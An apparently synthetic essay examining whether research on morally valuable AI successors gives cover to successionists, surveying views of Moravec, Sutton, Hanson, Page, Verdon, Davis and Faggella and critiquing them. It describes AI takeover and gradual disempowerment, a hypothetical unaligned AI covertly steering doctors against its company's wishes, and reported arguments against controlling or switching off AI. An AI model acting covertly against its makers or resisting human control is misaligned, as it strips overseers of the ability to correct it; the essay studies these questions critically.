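# Does work on morally valuable AI successors lend cover to those who welcome humanity's replacement?

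## What an AI successor is, and the two charges against planning for one

An AI successor is an AI, or a civilisation of them, that takes humanity's place in deciding the future. None exists today, but several companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, and nobody has a dependable method for keeping such a system under human control. A successor could seize power in a sudden takeover or gain it slowly, through what researchers call gradual disempowerment. *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (CBS News, 2026) illustrates the slow route with a firm that makes hammers. Once robots shape the steel faster than people can and AI agents run the business side, no human is the best candidate for any job there. If the same thing happened across an economy and its government, people would end up approving decisions made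 by AI.

Most people who study the risks of AI want to prevent humanity from losing control of it. Successor research, a much smaller body of work, concerns which AIs would be morally valuable if humanity did lose control, and how to make those AIs more likely. Its proponents generally offer it as a fallback, to be used only if efforts to keep AI aligned and under human control fail.

Some technologists say openly that AI should replace humanity, or that they would not mind if it did. Successor research is therefore open to two charges: that it makes this view respectable, and that it makes AI developers less careful. Both charges are easy to misunderstand because several words in the debate have more than one meaning.

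### What alignment leaves open

In the narrow sense, an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it fails. A hospital's AI that misreads a chart while trying to follow the doctors' wishes is still aligned. An unaligned AI is not trying to do what its makers or users want, however capable it is.

This definition doesn't require the wishes to be good. Philosophers therefore sometimes split the alignment problem in two, as Dale and Saad do in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. The technical problem is how to ensure that AIs act on an intended set of values. The normative problem is which values those should be, and Dale and Saad note that it has received relatively little attention. A company could solve the technical problem completely and still do harm with the result. For example, an aligned AI will work out how to fit more hens into each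 shed if a poultry producer wants that.

Conversely, an unaligned AI could have better goals than its makers in some respect. Suppose a drug company trains an AI to maximise sales, but the training goes wrong and the AI instead cares about patients. It quietly steers doctors towards a competitor's cheaper and better medicine. Its goals on this point are better than the company's, but the company still has good reason to be alarmed, because it did not intend those goals and cannot tell what else the AI might want.

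Some writers use "aligned" more broadly, for any AI whose effects on the world are good. In that sense, "good unaligned AI" is a contradiction, and someone who hears the phrase may reasonably suspect a trick. The narrow usage separates the question of whose wishes an AI serves from the question of whether the world it would bring about is good. An unaligned AI's own goals may be bad, worthless or good, and the definition gives no reason for optimism about how often they would be good.

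### Two ways an AI can matter

A moral patient is a being, such as a dog, whose interests count morally for its own sake. Whether any AI is or will be one remains unsettled, but Bradley and Saad (2025) hold in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that a system merits moral consideration if our evidence leaves a non-negligible probability that it is a moral patient. They distinguish two dangers in building such systems: that unaligned AIs will threaten humanity, and that humans will mistreat AIs that have interests. Reducing the first danger may increase the second, because developers try to make AI safe by confining it, watching it and altering its goals, which may well wrong a being with interests of its own.

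An AI can also matter because of what it would do to the world in pursuing its goals. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano stressed in a 2018 essay on AI successors that this is different from being a moral patient. This property bears most directly on who should run the future. The stock example of a worthless goal comes from the paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants only to turn matter into paperclips. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, points out that one can imagine a whole civilisation of conscious paperclip maximisers who take real satisfaction in each new paperclip, although people usually picture the maximiser as a mindless machine.

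Those beings would be moral patients, and torturing one would be wrong, but that doesn't mean anyone should be glad to see them take over the galaxy. An AI that experiences nothing might still make a fine successor if its goals led it to fill other planets with thriving people and animals, even though nobody could wrong it.

The two properties are connected, which is part of why people confuse them. If a successor fills the future with copies of itself, much of that future's value will depend on whether the copies feel anything. Barnett is more sympathetic to unaligned AIs than most writers on the subject, partly because the satisfaction of conscious paperclip makers might itself have value. But even if we must treat an AI decently, we need a separate argument to show that we should be content for it to rule, since people owe strangers decent treatment without owing them the government.

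### Four claims that people run together

With those distinctions in hand, it is possible to pull apart four claims about AI successors.

1. Some possible AIs would be better successors than others.
2. If humanity loses control, we should prefer that one of the better ones takes over.
3. A wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over control.
4. Replacement is welcome now.

Claim 1 is only a comparison, so denying it requires thinking that every possible AI successor is exactly as good as every other. A few people at opposite ends of the debate do seem committed to that. One might think that any future without humans in charge is worthless. Another might trust evolution so completely that whatever displaces us is fine by definition. So an enthusiast for replacement who does not care which AI replaces us rejects claim 1, which is the starting point of successor research.

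Claim 2 adds a condition, and only that "if" makes it cautious. As a preference, it follows almost directly from claim 1. But adopting it as a policy means that somebody has to spend time and money preparing for an event they are also trying to prevent, and the preparations might change the odds of the event.

Claim 3 is about handover, a deliberate transfer of control over humanity's future to an AI judged trustworthy, with humans surviving. Its wording includes "wiser" and "one day", so a person can accept it and still think that nobody now alive is competent to make the decision. It therefore differs from the resignation that Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity*, where an engineer at a large AI company tells her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI is the only outcome he can foresee, though not the one he prefers. Whether the companies are in effect planning for such a future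 became a public dispute late in 2026.

Claim 4 is the boldest form of successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligent life. Google co-founder Larry Page expressed this view early on, at a party in 2015. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* relays the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The journalist Sigal Samuel, writing for Vox, defines AI successionists as people who "think that artificial intelligence is our rightful heir". She says they believe it is wrong to keep such machines down, or even to align them with human values, and that humanity should give them the world even if humans go extinct as a result. This opposition to alignment helps distinguish them from people who hold only claims 1 and 2, who can want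 alignment to succeed and regard any successor as second best.

Torres (2026), who quotes Samuel's definition in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a larger group. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley also expect biological humans to be replaced, but want the replacements to be transformed humans, with minds uploaded to computers, rather than machines built from scratch. Torres doubts that ordinary humans would survive long in either case. That may be right, and the overlap deserves more attention than it gets, but the two hopes lead to different attitudes towards alignment. A person who wants to become digital needs an AI that does what she wants, so an unaligned AI would not meet her needs even if its own goals were admirable.

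Someone can accept claims 1 and 2 and still firmly reject claim 4. Suppose the parents of two small children write a will naming the mother's sister as guardian, because they think she would be better than the father's brother, who drinks. They have compared possible replacements for themselves and chosen one in case they die, but they do not want to die. If a visitor told them that the sister would do the job better than they do, and that they should make way for her this year, they would send him away. They could even accept something like claim 3, and expect that in forty years they will gladly leave the family's decisions to somebody else.

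Planning for an AI successor might differ from this case in two ways. No one who hears about the will concludes that the parents are dispensable, and the parents do not drive less carefully because they have chosen a good guardian. The two charges amount to saying that planning for an AI successor would have one or both of these effects.

### The two charges

Each charge is a claim about cause and effect. A critic can make either charge and still accept that claims 1 and 2 are true and that claim 4 does not follow from them, because publishing true claims can have bad consequences.

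The charge of moral cover is that successor research makes claim 4 respectable. Moral cover is the respectability that an act or view gains from appearing to have the support of serious moral reasoning. Philosophers and safety researchers publish careful work on which AI successors would be valuable. According to the charge, readers who miss the conditions in that work come away thinking that serious people regard replacement as an open option. Successionists would then meet less resistance, and people would debate remarks they would once have dismissed. A motte-and-bailey could add to this effect. Someone using it would claim that AI should replace us, retreat when challenged to the modest claim that some AIs would be better than others, and later return to the first claim.

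The stakes are partly political. In a summary of an interview for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Qureshi says her guest worries that safety policy is hard to advance if prominent people cannot even agree that humans should stay in control.

If the charge is correct, we would expect successionists to cite successor research or borrow its vocabulary, and to do so more after a well-known publication than before it. We would also expect them to fall back on claims 1 and 2 when challenged. People who have read the research should find claim 4 more acceptable than similar people who have not, which an experimenter could test by randomly assigning the reading. Evidence that successionists draw on quite different sources, or held the same view in the same form before the research existed, would count against the charge.

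Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, offers a rival explanation for the spread of successionism. He observes that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and expects this discomfort to favour ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable, since any of these relieves the tension. If discomfort is the main cause, successionism would spread even if no philosopher wrote about good successors. But the same account could also support the charge, because people seeking relief may seize on a respectable argument when they find one. The charge therefore depends on how much the research adds to the growth that would have occurred anyway.

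The moral hazard charge is that successor research makes developers less careful. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when the harm from failure seems smaller or falls on others. Insurance is the textbook case. For AI, the supposed insurance is the belief that a system that escapes control might do something worthwhile with the future.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a future under human control is worth 100, a future under a worthless successor is worth 0, and a developer puts the chance of losing control at 10%. The expected value of going ahead is 90. If successor research raises the likely successor's value from 0 to 20, the expected value rises to 92, which is the benefit the researchers want. But each percentage point cut from the risk now adds only 0.8 instead of 1, so a developer who weighs safety against speed this way has a fifth less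 reason to reduce the risk. If she relaxes her safety efforts and the chance of losing control rises to 12.5%, the expected value falls back to 90 and the benefit is gone, and if the chance rises any further, the research has done net harm.

So a critic who shows that the research makes developers less careful hasn't yet shown that it makes things worse overall. The critic also has to show that the loss of care is large enough to outweigh the research's benefits. The calculation adds up value across possible futures, so it leaves out a concern many people would put first, which is that even a good successor does nothing for the people it kills or disempowers.

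Evidence for this charge would come from inside the AI companies. If the charge is right, developers who know the research and believe it would accept higher risks than colleagues who do not. They would put less money and time into alignment and settle for weaker safeguards before a release. Some might mention the possible worth of a successor when defending a decision to continue. None of this would appear if developers have never heard of the research, or if commercial pressure and fear of rivals already determine how much care they take. A correlation alone would not show that the research made developers less careful, since a developer who already half welcomes replacement may be both more likely to read about good successors and less worried about control.

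The two charges also concern different audiences. Moral cover depends on what the wider public comes to see as a decent opinion, while moral hazard depends only on the few hundred people who decide how much risk a company takes. If a research group shared its results privately with AI developers, successionists would have nothing to quote, but the results would still reach the people whose caution matters most.

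## AI as humanity's children or as the next step in evolution

The charge of moral cover concerns people who believe that AI should replace humanity, or that it would be acceptable if it did. Some of them have been publishing their reasons since the 1980s. The best known are mostly scientists and entrepreneurs. They describe AI as humanity's offspring or as the next stage in the history of the universe, and often as both.

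People who describe AI as humanity's children or as the next step in evolution don't all make the same claim. Some think replacing humanity would be good, and others think it would be acceptable. Still others only predict that it will happen, and someone who predicts it with dread is not a successionist.

### Machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea of AI as humanity's children a name in *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988). Part of his argument is that our genes usually survive in our relatives, but our minds are lost when we die. "Too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us," he wrote. A machine that inherited human thought would preserve them. He therefore looked forward to a "postbiological" world and, in a passage that accompanies a review by Rasmus, insisted that "What awaits is not oblivion". Elsewhere he called the machines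 "ourselves in more potent form", as quoted in Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*.

According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a hostile survey of such views, Moravec described himself in 1989 as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century" and who suggests ways to help the process along.

Yet Moravec's own account of how this would happen is gentle. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he expected four generations of robots, about a decade apart, the first with the computing power of a reptile's brain in the 2000s and the last with that of a human's in the 2030s. As robots took over the work, governments would tax the robot industries and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". Around 2050, humans would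 still be the only voters, and they would protect their pensions by writing laws directly into the software of robot companies. Moravec saw little wrong with keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it.

So for at least several decades, Moravec's plan depends on something close to solving technical alignment. He thought the eventual result would be good, and let readers decide whether to call it a "worthy successor" (a phrase the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella now uses for his own position) or a transformed humanity.

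Richard Sutton compares AIs to children to argue against the sort of control Moravec took for granted. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He asked the Wall Street Journal whether you would want a button that could turn off your child for doing the wrong thing, as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. According to *What is the future of AI alignment?*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk in Toronto, he has also said that treating powerful AIs as mere slaves would be unethical.

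The comparison of AI to humanity's children is partly right. Good parents don't want a lifelong veto over their children, and they expect their grandchildren to hold some opinions they would hate. If people in 1600 had been able to fix their descendants' values, we would be worse off.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Sutton on the comparison in an interview in September 2025. Patel argued that kinship is a weak reason to hand over power, since Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to do so. He added that parents try to raise children who are honest and refuse to do harm, without planning their careers for them, and proposed this as a reasonable target for AI. Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but said people can still give their children a good education without such agreement.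 By the end, Sutton had accepted much of this and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

Sutton's argument depends heavily on that condition. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit objects that most people want their own children to inherit the future, and that the main routes to replacement are therefore force and trickery. If he is right about what people want, succession in the near future would not meet Sutton's own condition.

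The comparison between AI and children has other limits. A child is born helpless, with the same kind of brain as everyone else, and takes about twenty years to grow up among adults who have seen many children before. A grown son who turns violent can't be switched off, but the police can intervene, and he can't make a million copies of himself. Children also take over because their parents grow old and die, and they don't ordinarily hasten those deaths.

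### Descendants by definition

One way to answer these complaints is to deny that the comparison is an analogy. The economist Robin Hanson says in a 2026 post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, that AIs are literally our descendants.

Hanson begins by claiming that evolved things are wary of rivals that exist alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. Which attitude we should take to AI then depends on what counts as a descendant. Hanson takes his definition from the general theory of Darwinian selection, in which DNA is only a special case. Selection can favour anything that tends to cause similar things with the same tendency, and those later things are its descendants. He says human evolution has run mostly through culture for many hundreds of thousands of years, so someone who picks up your habits is your descendant in this sense, even if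 you aren't her parent.

Hanson acknowledges that this definition of descendants is very wide. Under it, if you kick some pebbles and they knock others in the same direction, those pebbles are your descendants, though poor ones, because they share few of your features and friction soon stops them. An avalanche lasts a little longer. A computer virus that can alter its own copies might start a longer-lasting line, and a novel that leads other writers to produce similar novels also counts.

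Hanson counts nearly everything we influence as a descendant, so he needs a way to rank them. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to spread widely in many different circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to rank high because AIs are already absorbing about as much of our culture as they can. He thinks DNA was always going to be a temporary way of storing our traits.

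Several readers replied that he had broadened the word's meaning, but that the affection people attach to it did not extend to the new meaning. One wrote that people care about particular human beings and traits that humans share, and rarely about descendants as such. Another observed that instinct and tradition have taught us to want human children but not AI ones, and especially not if the AIs would drive the human ones extinct.

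These replies are a version of an old objection, usually traced to the philosopher David Hume, that we can't conclude how things ought to be just from how they are. Hanson reports that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants. Even if they do, that doesn't by itself show that we should, just as nobody thinks we should fight over mates more because evolved creatures tend to do so.

Hanson's own ranking also counts against the most worrying cases. An AI that pushed aside our grandchildren would do about as much harm to our other descendants as anything could, so it would fail badly on one of the four tests. Hanson says that future AIs are descendants and not coexisting rivals, but an AI exists alongside its makers from the day they switch it on, so the wariness he describes would seem to apply as well. He argues that AIs deserve indulgence, which is well short of saying that humans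 should die out for them, but he clearly regards their taking over as acceptable and probably good.

### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

One can also drop the family language and ask why being human should matter. Larry Page did so in an argument with Elon Musk. According to Truthdig, Page said that if people let digital minds be free, "the outcome is almost certain to be good", and accused a critic of speciesism. The word comes from the debate about animals, where it means a bias in favour of one's own species that resembles racism. Page applied it to people who think less of a mind because it runs on silicon.

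Musk gave his version under oath in 2026, during his lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit model. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page answered that this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" and called him a speciesist for caring more about humans than about AI.

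Truthdig and Musk attribute two different positions to Page. In Truthdig's account, he makes an optimistic forecast about free digital minds, which someone could hold while expecting humans to flourish beside them, whereas Musk remembers him not minding extinction. Neither version comes from anything Page published, and Musk had a reason to make the story vivid, since he was telling the court that OpenAI exists because of that quarrel. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk lost the case in May, but the verdict was about OpenAI and isn't evidence of what Page said. In The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Page imagines many kinds of intelligence competing for resources "and the best would win". If that is his view, he may think that winning makes an intelligence the best.

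The accusation of speciesism is partly right, because if an AI could suffer, being made of silicon would be no excuse for ignoring its pain. But this adds the AI's interests to ours without making ours count for less. Anyone who weighs all interests equally would still see the death of eight billion people as a catastrophe. If a woman who opposes racism objected to another group's plan to kill everyone in her town, it would be strange to call her prejudiced.

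Page would need two more premises to get from "AIs count too" to "extinction would be fine": that the AIs' future would be valuable enough to make up for the loss, and that this would make the loss acceptable. Calling someone "speciesist" doesn't establish either premise, though Matthew Barnett has offered utilitarian reasons for something like the first.

### The next stage of the universe

Sutton makes his broader case from the point of view of the universe. He told Patel that its history has four great stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities.

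Sutton considers the latest change so important because it is a shift from replication to design. People, like plants and animals, are replicators. Parents can make an intelligent being, but they don't know how its intelligence works. Someone who designs a mind understands it and can therefore change it deliberately and much faster, and designed minds will go on to design others. Sutton thinks we should be proud of bringing this about. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) again called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and added that, if so, people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

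Today's AI fits this scheme badly. Developers set up a training process and feed it huge amounts of data, but they understand only part of what comes out, so by Sutton's criterion a large language model has a good deal in common with a baby. In the same interview, Patel complained about giving power so quickly to "entities we don't fully understand".

A later stage is also not necessarily a better one, since bright stars eventually burn out. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another well-known AI researcher, does say which direction he admires. Truthdig quotes him as saying that humans will not remain "the crown of creation", and that this is okay because we are a tiny part of a scheme leading the universe towards higher complexity. But complexity is a strange thing to value for its own sake, since a tumour can be more complex than the tissue it destroys.

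The most elaborate argument of this type comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants advanced AI built as fast as possible. Its leading thinker is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, wrote the argument down as a list of quick points, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Life began when matter that was far from equilibrium rearranged itself to draw energy from its surroundings and preserve its own form. The physicist Jeremy England calls this process dissipative adaptation.
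2. The laws of physics make some futures exponentially more likely than others, namely those in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to use).
3. More copies of an organism use up free energy faster, which explains why life replicates and makes evolution a special case of the same tendency.
4. Intelligence does on a shorter timescale what evolution does on a long one, because it lets an organism spot patterns that lead to resources.
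5. States and companies are organisms on a larger scale, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that steers resources to the ones civilisation finds useful.
6. Such a system adapts best when it contains a lot of variety and nobody controls it from the top, so regulators should leave new technologies to the market.
7. People should therefore speed the process up and help intelligence move into non-biological bodies, since most of the free energy lies beyond the solar system.

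Verdon and his co-author call this following the "will of the universe", and they profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They compare people who insist on the human form to those who once put the Earth at the centre of the cosmos. They add that we would not be here if every species among our ancestors had feared the new branches growing from it. They respond to the worry that unconscious machines might inherit everything by saying that evolution would put such "zombie" minds at a disadvantage, but they give no evidence for this. If they are wrong, the process they want to accelerate could fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing.

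One problem with the argument is that England himself was cautious about the physics. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an online discussion, cites a 2015 paper in which he warned that dissipative adaptation should seem "too simple an idea to be true", partly because the reality is more complicated than his account.

Even if we grant the physics, the argument switches concepts partway through. Step 2 is about turning free energy into entropy, but when Verdon and his co-author describe their goal, civilisations are turning free energy into "utility" on ever grander scales. Entropy and utility are very different. A forest fire produces plenty of entropy but doesn't benefit the forest's owner. Step 6 makes a similar leap. It relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. But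 fitness here means success in reproducing, so even a strain of influenza can be very fit.

The large step from "is" to "ought" comes at the end of the argument. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. He explains that it is the will of the universe that she die, because the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body will nourish younger living things, and he spends the rest of the appointment on the science of soil. Everything he says about soil could be true, and she would still be right to want the treatment.

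A defender of Verdon could answer that he recommends going along with the process only because resisting it is futile. But then the argument would no longer show that the outcome is good, and it would be unclear why a process too strong to resist needs a movement to help it along.

It is hard to say how far e/acc as a whole is successionist. Verdon agreed in 2022 that the consciousness he wants to preserve need not be human, according to Truthdig, and later said he doubted that humans are the final form of living beings. He thinks it is good for non-biological minds to lead, but does not say that humans must disappear. Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator and a self-described member of e/acc, denies that it means replacing humans with robots. One issue of the movement's newsletter says "We are humans, and we love humans", while another says that e/acc "isn't human-centric".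 Truthdig suspects that the friendlier statements are marketing. They may equally be sincere, since anyone can adopt the e/acc label without having read Verdon's writing on thermodynamics.

### The argument that nobody can stop it

Sutton's second argument, which he laid out for Patel, has four steps. First, no government or organisation speaks for humanity, so there is no agreed view of how the world should be run. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to digital intelligence or to humans augmented by technology.

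The last of Sutton's four steps is the weakest. Intelligence does bring power, but the most intelligent people don't run the world, and most of them work for someone else. A superintelligent AI would have a far bigger advantage, but it could still gain enormous wealth and pass it on to the people it worked for, if it wanted to. Alignment research is about whether it would want to, and Sutton's argument doesn't address that.

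Patel accepted all four steps but still disagreed about what to do, because succession covers a wide range of futures. When Sutton said that humanity's record isn't very good and that he was therefore open to change, Patel imagined living in Russia in the early 1900s and hearing that the tsar was governing badly and the country needed change. Patel said the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and he would want to know which kind was being proposed before he supported it. Sutton replied that people should try to make the future good but shouldn't feel entitled to a good outcome merely because they were here first.

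Truthdig quotes Sutton as saying in 2023 that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist succession. He made his acceptance conditional when he spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Landymore reports him as saying that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK".

There is a tension between calling something inevitable and telling people not to resist it, since resistance could not prevent it anyway. Sutton's explanation seems to be that attempts at control would themselves do damage. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, a report of a talk in Singapore, he says that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and that central authorities may abuse their power or become authoritarian. This is a serious worry, but it concerns how people resist, so somebody who hated the idea of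 replacement could share it completely.

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, make a fuller case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Their evidence is that inventors keep making the same discoveries independently. Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. They also argue that whole civilisations converge. When Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, currency and a professional army in a society that had developed apart from his own for over ten thousand years.

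They also address the obvious counterexamples. America nearly gave up on nuclear power, but it had coal and gas to burn instead. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite treaties and pressure. The ban on human cloning has held for only a generation, and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. AI that does entire jobs would give an advantage immediately, so Barnett and his co-founders expect that no country will be able to do without it.

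This is good evidence that inventions tend to appear once their prerequisites exist, but weaker evidence about when they arrive and what people do with them. The paper concedes that regulation can cause delay, and a ten-year delay could matter a great deal if researchers needed that long to make AI safe. Nuclear weapons are also mixed evidence. Governments built thousands of them, but most countries have none and no government has used one in war since 1945, so people have had some control over that technology.

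To their credit, Barnett and colleagues argue separately for why full automation would be desirable, instead of treating its inevitability as a reason to be glad. They say it would bring people material abundance, longer lives and less pain. The essay is about jobs, not who should rule, and it does not call for humanity's replacement. Kulveit quotes a line from it among his raw materials for successionism, which is partly fair, because the claim that technology can't be stopped can also be used to support other conclusions. A world in which no human does useful work might also slide into gradual disempowerment, though the essay does not welcome that outcome.

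### Humanity as a bootloader

In August 2014 Musk tweeted "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was looking increasingly probable. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and then has no further role. In April 2025 Musk wrote, this time without the word "hope", that humanity increasingly appears to be one.

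Both tweets are forecasts. The earlier one is plainly unhappy, while the later one's tone is unclear. In *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay in Arena, Ginevra Davis treats the change as a sign that Musk had given up, although she also hears some awe in it. She then argues, as Musk did not, that being a bootloader could be the meaning of human life.

Davis starts from a sense of "purpose" that requires no designer. The purpose of a finch's curved beak is to crack nuts, because that is why such beaks exist and what finches use them for. She argues that carbon chemistry can start life by itself in warm water, which no computer chip could do, but that silicon is much better for thinking. A digital mind could copy itself, try a different improvement on each copy and keep the original as a backup, while a person who wants a better brain has to risk the only one she has. Davis concludes that carbon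 minds have to come first and build the silicon ones, and that "man evolved to mine the silicon".

Davis knows that having a function doesn't automatically give life meaning. She cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined humans learning that aliens had bred them for food. This would explain why we are here, but nobody would find it fulfilling. She therefore says that a proper meaning of life must be cosmic in scale, personal to ordinary people, and good. Superintelligence would easily meet the condition of scale. She thinks it would also be personal, because developers train AI on almost everything people have put online. It would therefore carry a faint impression of nearly everyone who has posted something.

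The hard question is whether it would be good. She argues that if goodness is a real feature of the universe, a mind far smarter than ours should be able to find it. If it isn't, in her view, nothing ever mattered, and we lose nothing when an AI destroys all that we hold dear.

Neither half is convincing. An AI might discover what is good and not care, much as a skilled con man understands how his victims will feel. Things can also matter to people without having any cosmic importance, as the pain of a broken leg does. Davis recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known predictor of AI doom, held something like her view in 1996, when he was seventeen and called building superintelligence the "Interim Meaning of Life". He gave it up around 2005, after deciding that the universe contains no built-in goodness that would guide an AI.

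Davis says the outcome could be extremely bad for humanity, and she imagines aliens who visit in ten thousand years and find only machines at work on projects of their own. She still defends the gamble, which she calls an act of trust and hope, and is willing to make it on everyone's behalf.

### Who welcomes replacement and who does not

The table sorts the main figures by how far they go toward welcoming humanity's replacement. The rankings are judgements based on their published or reported words, and several of them have said different things at different times.

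| Person | Date | Statement | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988–1994 | Machines are our "mind children", and humans can retire in comfort | Good |
| Larry Page | 2015 | Digital life is the desirable next step (as others recall it) | Good; on Musk's account, acceptable even if humans die out |
| Guillaume Verdon | 2022 | Intelligence should spread beyond biological bodies | Good |
| Richard Sutton | 2023–2026 | Succession is inevitable, and we should not resist it | Inevitable, and at least acceptable |
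| Robin Hanson | 2026 | AIs are literally descendants, and worthy ones | Acceptable, probably good |
| Ginevra Davis | 2026 | Humans are an intermediary step towards greater minds | Good, as a gamble |
| Mechanize founders | 2025 | AI will do all jobs, and we should be glad | Inevitable and good, but only about work |
| Elon Musk | 2014, 2025 | Humanity looks like a bootloader for superintelligence | Increasingly likely; unwelcome in 2014 |
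| Sam Altman | 2017 | We can merge with AI or fade away | Prefers merging |
| Marc Andreessen | 2023 | Humans will always be masters of technology | Rejects replacement |

Andreessen, a venture capitalist, often appears on lists of successionists because he supports e/acc and opposes almost any restraint on AI. But his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* describes people as "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", and says that the machines work for us. One may well doubt that people will remain AI's masters if they build it as fast as possible, but that is a disagreement with Andreessen about what will happen. It gives no reason to think he would be pleased to see humans lose.

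Altman, who runs OpenAI, is a more awkward case. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he used the same metaphor as Musk, writing that humans can either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or "figure out what a successful merge looks like". He wants to avoid the bootloader outcome. In May 2026 he tweeted that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

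The Nation, like Torres, describes merging with AI as another way of replacing humanity. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, but he didn't say what would happen to people who declined or couldn't afford it.

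## Replacement only by a worthy successor, and how common such views are

Most of those who welcome humanity's replacement say little about which AI should replace it. Sutton and Verdon, for instance, largely leave the choice to evolution. Daniel Faggella, however, thinks humanity should give way only to a "worthy successor". He runs Emerj, a firm that does market research on AI, and hosts The Trajectory, a podcast about what should come after humanity. He regularly asks scientists and philosophers what would make a successor worthy.

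Faggella therefore asks a question that successor researchers also ask, but he holds the view that critics fear their research encourages. He is the successionist whom an outsider could most easily mistake for a successor researcher.

### What would make a successor worthy

Faggella defines a worthy successor as one so capable and wise that you would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path ...". He says that creating one should be the "moral aim" of advanced AI. His definition appears in WIRED's report on a gathering he held in San Francisco in 2025. The Center for Genetics and Society republished the opening of that report.

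This only specifies how good a successor has to be. Faggella's reasons for valuing humans give a better idea of what it has to be like. In *The International Governance of AI*, an essay written after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, he says that people are morally valuable because of their rich consciousness and their ability to understand and create. Both come in degrees, and neither obviously requires a human body. By this reasoning, a machine that felt and understood more than we do would matter more than we do.

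These grounds would presumably rule out many AIs. A mindless paperclip maximiser would have no experiences, and even a conscious one would show little creativity, since it would use its intelligence to make the same object forever.

Faggella also calls what he wants more of "potentia", the Latin word for power. *Alignment and succession*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the word as an evasion. It argues that when people name one thing as the source of all value, that thing usually has an absurd maximum. Complexity, on one standard mathematical measure, is greatest in random noise. Entropy is greatest in a dispersed cloud of gas, and its opposite, negentropy, is greatest in a motionless universe at absolute zero. On this view, a new word like "potentia" avoids the problem only because nobody has defined it well enough to find its maximum.

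One reader replied that potentia isn't a quantity to push as high as possible. The reader took it to mean life growing more complex in ways that respect individual humans, and said that the podcast questions whether humans need to be in charge without assuming that AIs will take their place. This was explicitly a personal reading, and it is hard to square with Faggella's invitation to the San Francisco event. He wrote that the event was about a "posthuman transition" and not about "AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task.)

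How much the vagueness matters depends on how the idea is used. People can often say which of two patients is healthier without a precise definition of health, and a rough idea of potentia might likewise be enough to rank possible AIs. But Faggella also needs a threshold above which an AI is good enough to take over from us, and if people set it wrongly, they may have no chance to correct it.

Consciousness makes the threshold harder to apply, because nobody has a reliable test for it in machines. An AI that has learned from human writing can describe bliss whether or not it feels any. The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, an episode with the astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, has "If they're conscious, we should step aside" in its full title. Rees thinks losing our species would be less of a tragedy than wasting the chance to seed a far more diverse future. But anyone who wanted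 to act on his condition would first need to know whether an AI met it.

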